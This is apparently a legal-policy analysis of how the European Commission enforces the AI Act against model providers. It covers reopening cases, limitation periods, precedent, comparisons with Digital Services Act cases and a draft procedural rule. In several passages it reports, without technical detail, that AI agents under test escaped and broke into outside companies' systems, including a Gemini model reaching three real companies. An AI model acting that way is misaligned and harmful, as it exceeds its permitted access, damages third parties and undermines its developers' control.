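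Under Article 6(2), the Commission can reopen a closed case if it based the closure on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, if a laboratory claimed that an agent had reached only one outside company, and a former employee later showed that it had reached four, the Commission could reopen the case about the escape and seek a fine for the false answer. It can also reopen a case if commitments are not respected, if measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

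The March draft allowed reopening "at any time", according to PPC Land. The Commission removed those words, but this makes little practical difference. The final list of reasons for reopening begins with "including", so other reasons may also be enough, and the time limit for imposing a fine would have applied with or without the removed words.

### How long the Commission has

Article 10 of the procedural regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, as with a missing copyright policy, the five years start when it ends. A false answer probably counts as a single breach on the day the provider sends it, as the Commission held for false information in the General Electric merger case.

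Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five years. These steps include requesting information or access to a model, opening proceedings, and inviting the provider to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time when a court is reviewing the Commission's decision.

In a hypothetical example, a provider gives a false answer on 14 September 2026. The AI Office becomes suspicious and sends further requests in 2029 and 2033.

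| Event | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|
| False answer on 14 September 2026 | 14 September 2031 |
| Further request on 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2034 |
| Another request on 1 June 2033 | 14 September 2036 |

The request in 2033 would extend the period to June 2038, but the ten-year limit ends it on 14 September 2036. Both that date and 14 September 2031 are Sundays, so the EU's rules on counting time may extend each deadline by a day.

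A request probably restarts the limitation period only for the conduct it concerns. The regulation refers to action taken for an investigation "in respect of" particular conduct, so a letter about copyright in 2029 should not give the Commission more time to punish a false answer about security. It is harder to tell which conduct a broad questionnaire concerns, which gives providers another reason to check the stated purpose of a request.

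Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Attempts to enforce payment restart this period too.

### Steps taken by December 2026

By early December 2026, the requests for information were the only formal enforcement step against model providers that the Commission had publicly confirmed. It had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 measure, interim measures, formal proceedings or preliminary findings for any of them. When Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall models, he was describing what the Act allows, and the Commission did not publicly request a recall afterwards.

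Bloomberg expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, these could open in December or slip to January. Reuters and, in Greece, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report, but both rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

Bloomberg's sources said the summer's break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under that theory, the first formal cases would centre on the disputed question of whether the Act covers testing. The Commission would have to address that question in its preliminary findings, and both companies could then contest its position in their replies.

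## What the first requests establish for later investigations

The requests the Commission sent in 2026 under Article 91 of the AI Act are precedents only in the everyday sense that people expect the AI Office to do something similar next time. In EU law, nothing the Commission does in an individual case sets a precedent in the strict sense, which later decision-makers must follow unless the new case differs in a way that matters.

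### How far past practice limits the Commission

The EU courts can interpret the AI Act differently from how the Commission has applied it. The Commission can also change its own practice. In Dansk Rørindustri (C-189/02 P, 2005), makers of heating pipes complained that the Commission had calculated their cartel fines with a method it published only after the cartel had ended. The Court of Justice rejected the complaint because companies must allow for the possibility that fines will rise.

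The principle of equal treatment makes some changes harder. The Commission must treat comparable companies alike unless it has an objective reason not to. Google may be a test of this. Soares reported its disclosure on 18 September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. The Commission has publicly confirmed requests about such incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it opened cases against those two but not Google, they could ask the Commission to explain the difference. They would probably still have to pay any fine, since EU courts do not let a company escape the law because another company did.

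The protection of legitimate expectations helps companies less, because a pattern of behaviour rarely amounts to the precise assurance that the courts require. For example, if the AI Office phoned a company before sending its first formal letter, the company cannot insist on a call before the next letter.

Published rules bind the Commission more firmly. Its procedural regulation is law, and the Commission must follow it until it amends the text. Guidelines are less binding, but in Dansk Rørindustri the Court also held that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on when it sends Article 91 requests or what happens if a recipient does not reply.

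The Commission can also give brief reasons for a decision that follows its settled practice, but must explain more fully when a decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones, as the Court held in a 1975 case brought by Belgian wallpaper manufacturers (73/74).

Suppose that by 2030 the AI Office has sent 200 letters titled "simple request" and has always sent a reminder before seeking to fine a provider for not replying. The Commission then fines a provider that ignored its first letter, without sending a reminder. The provider could not get the fine annulled on past practice alone, because Article 101 does not require a reminder. But the Commission would have to explain why it treated this provider differently, and a court might reduce the fine. If the Commission had promised a reminder in published guidelines, the provider would have a real chance of having the fine annulled.

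Through its letters, the AI Office can therefore establish a standard format, a usual deadline and the order in which it approaches companies, but not whether a provider must answer the first letter or whether Article 91 covers unreleased models. If the Commission fined a provider, its decision would settle such a question for that provider, and others would take it into account, but the final ruling would rest with the Court of Justice. The replies to the August letters did not settle these questions either, because the companies may have thought they had to answer or only that it was wise to.

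### Which habits are likely to last

The AI Office has used its power for only a few months, so the only evidence for any pattern is a handful of public statements. Some patterns follow from the Act itself, so they are more likely to last than those that arose from convenience.

There is good evidence that the Commission makes informal contact before sending a formal letter. Its help desk describes dialogue as its first tool, and Virkkunen gave the same explanation in August for leaving some providers out. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that Commission officials were already talking to the two companies about the hacking incidents on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. Talks also suit an office with few staff because they let it find out what documents exist before it drafts its questions. The practice will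 probably continue, although the Act makes it optional and the AI Office may skip it in an emergency.

These talks do not guarantee that a company will avoid a formal request. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in close contact with the AI Office, yet by late November each had received two. According to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), Regnier confirmed the number at a press briefing on 25 November and said both companies had answered both requests, the second only the day before. Cooperation may have kept a provider off the August list, but it did not prevent a request once the AI Office had questions about a particular incident.

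The division between safety and copyright follows the Act, which covers them in separate articles that apply to different groups of providers. The two subjects also require different expertise. These are good evidence that the AI Office will keep asking about them separately, but weaker evidence that it will send separate letters, because Mätzler's account suggests that some companies may have received both sets of questions together.

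Of the practices in the first requests, the Commission's silence about the recipients is the least likely to continue. dpa-AFX was naming OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October, and in November Regnier discussed their replies in front of journalists, refusing only to disclose how many incidents they had reported. Confidentiality rules protect the contents of an answer, but nothing in Article 91 prevents the Commission from naming the company it asked. Under the Digital Services Act, it usually announces the name itself. The Commission may well stay silent about the next broad survey, because naming 30 companies would suggest that all of them are under suspicion, and be more open about requests that concern a known event.

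Asking extra questions about models with systemic risk is the practice most likely to last. The AI Office needs information about Article 55 from the providers it applies to, and has little ground to request it from others. The evidence that the first requests followed this practice is weak, because only Mätzler describes these questions as an addition to the general ones. Virkkunen's remark that the safety questions went to leading developers is consistent with that description.

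### What the Digital Services Act record predicts

The Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest online platforms, has the longest comparable record. A request for information is usually the first formal step. In slides for member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission stressed that the AI Office would remain one of its departments rather than become an agency. It said this would ensure cooperation with its enforcement of the platform laws.

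X received its first request on 12 October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel. The Commission asked X how it was handling illegal content and disinformation. X had six days to answer the urgent questions about its crisis response and until the end of the month for the rest. The Commission warned that if X did not reply, it could ask again by decision.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, a little over nine weeks after the request, and cited X's replies among its reasons. It sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost 26 months after the first request.

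The Commission fined X for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, shortcomings in its public advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these was the subject of the first request. When it imposed the fine, the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content. It could document the faults it punished by looking at the site and trying out its tools.

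Other requests had different outcomes, as the table shows. The last column gives the position at the end of 2025.

| Company or service | Request | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 October 2023 | Illegal content, disinformation | Proceedings after two months, fine after 26 |
| TikTok | 19 October 2023 | Illegal content, protection of minors | Proceedings after four months |
| Meta | 19 October 2023 | Illegal content, disinformation | Proceedings after six months |
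| AliExpress | 6 November 2023 | Illegal products | Proceedings after four months |
| Pornhub | 13 June 2024 | Protection of minors | Proceedings after eleven months |
| Amazon | 15 November 2023 | Illegal products | No proceedings |
| LinkedIn | 14 March 2024 | Advertising based on sensitive data | LinkedIn withdrew the feature, no proceedings |
| Bing | 14 March 2024 | Risks of generative AI | Second request by decision, no proceedings |

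A request can achieve its purpose without a formal case, as it did with LinkedIn. Civil society groups had complained that advertisers could target people according to the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which can reveal their politics or health. The Commission asked about it in March 2024, and by June LinkedIn had switched off the function in the EU.

The request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is the closest in subject to the AI Act. The Commission wanted to know how Bing managed risks such as invented answers and deepfakes from its AI features before the 2024 European elections. Microsoft's first reply left out internal documents, so in May the Commission adopted a decision ordering the company to produce them within ten days or risk daily penalties. By the end of 2025, this had still not led to formal proceedings.

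The Commission also sent broad surveys. In January 2024 it asked 17 platforms and search engines what data they made available to researchers. Most never faced a case on that subject, although the Commission later made findings against a few.

On this record, most of the companies that received letters in August will probably hear nothing more, or get a few further questions. A company whose failure is already public has more reason to expect a case. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. That would be about two to five months after the first request, depending on whether the companies received it in August or October, and within the usual range for platforms. If a case opened in mid-January 2027 and took as long as the one against X, the fine would come around the start of 2029.

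This prediction is tentative, partly because the platforms in the table are few, and the Commission selected them by first pursuing the cases it thought important. The Commission could also threaten Microsoft with daily penalties after a poor reply, but it has no clear power to impose them on a model provider.

Evidence is also harder to get than in the X case, where anyone with an account could check the blue checkmarks. Very few people outside a laboratory can tell how it isolated a model during a test, so the Commission depends far more on the companies' answers. This dependence could slow an AI case down. It might also lead the Commission to pursue failings it can prove from public sources or its own files, such as a missing training-data summary or an incident report it never received, even if it began by asking about a break-in.

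A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to address whether the AI Act covers models in testing, whereas X did not dispute that the Digital Services Act applied to its network.

Politics could speed up or delay the timetable. The American government attacked the fine against X as discrimination against US companies, and later that month it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Proceedings against two of the most valuable American AI companies could provoke a similar response. But the Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, and the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission might hold back to protect talks on that agreement, or open a case to show that its rules work.

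### The autumn draft for AI systems

The Commission published draft procedural rules on 12 October 2026. They cover the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which are those built on their provider's own model and those inside very large platforms and search engines. According to Rijo, the draft has nine articles, which deal with access to the file, procedural safeguards and limitation periods. The consultation closed on 9 November.

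The draft copies much of the procedural regulation for model providers. It has the same five-year and ten-year limits for imposing a fine, and companies would again see the unredacted evidence only through outside advisers. A company that has learned the procedure for its model would therefore find much of it familiar if the AI Office investigated its chatbot.

The differences come mainly from the Omnibus's stronger powers. The draft lists six steps that restart the five-year period, while the procedural regulation lists four. The longer list would make little difference in practice, because the four are only examples. The procedural regulation also has a chapter on evaluating models, with rules for choosing outside experts. For AI systems, the AI Office instead has inspection powers under the new Article 75a.

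The Omnibus also uses the term "undertaking", so a system counts as built on its provider's own model even if a sister company developed the model. Because Article 101 does not use that term, a subsidiary has another argument that its maximum fine should be based only on its own turnover.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and equal treatment on time limits. Both points matter for the model rules too. A company's answer to the August survey could later become evidence in a case against a rival, where the company would be a third party. Under Article 13(2) of the procedural regulation, only "the provider concerned" can ask for more time,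 while anyone who objects to disclosing a document has one week.

The draft may still change, as the draft procedural regulation did, but the Commission is unlikely to create a very different procedure for the same office. The current draft is better evidence of the Commission's future practice than anything in the August letters.

### Real enforcement, or too little too late

The Commission presents the requests as proof that the Act works. Cornelißen quotes Regnier as saying in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), from early October, reports that the EU considers the law powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans.

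Some lawyers also take the requests seriously. Mätzler wrote that the first letter was "not as simple as the title may suggest" and headed part of his article "The AI Office has done its homework". WSGR Data Advisor had already advised providers in August to decide who would handle a formal request and who would check the answer for accuracy. Months before the Commission used its power to request information, Christoph, who does not represent providers, called that power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture" because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without knowing how companies trained their models and what the models can do.

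Critics in the European Parliament want the AI Office to move faster. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The August requests came after he said this and may have addressed part of his complaint.

The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a broader demand in an open letter to EU leaders in November. MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report, such as computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers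 declare about themselves.

The AI Office can collect answers from 30 companies with one questionnaire, but checking even one answer about a model's behaviour takes people who can test the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. Until the office evaluates a model, nobody outside the companies will know how reliable the answers are.

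The August letters went mainly to providers that had not engaged with the AI Office, although the incidents that alarmed the public had happened at companies already in talks with it. This was a sensible choice for a survey of basic duties, since the AI Office knew least about the companies that had ignored it. The complaint that it approached the wrong companies would be fair if the letters had been its only response to the break-ins, but it also sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Scannell objects that the Act does not cover development and testing, which implies that the AI Office is asking those two companies about the wrong events.

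Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied immediately when Bloomberg asked about possible proceedings, according to Stanciuc. By 6 December the Commission had not found either company in breach of the Act.

The Commission sent its first letters three weeks after its powers began, so it is unfair to call this step slow. By comparison, it took about seven weeks to send X its first request after the Digital Services Act started to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The criticism is stronger for the steps that follow, because leading laboratories release new models every few months. A case that took as long as the one against X would end with a decision about models that few people still used.
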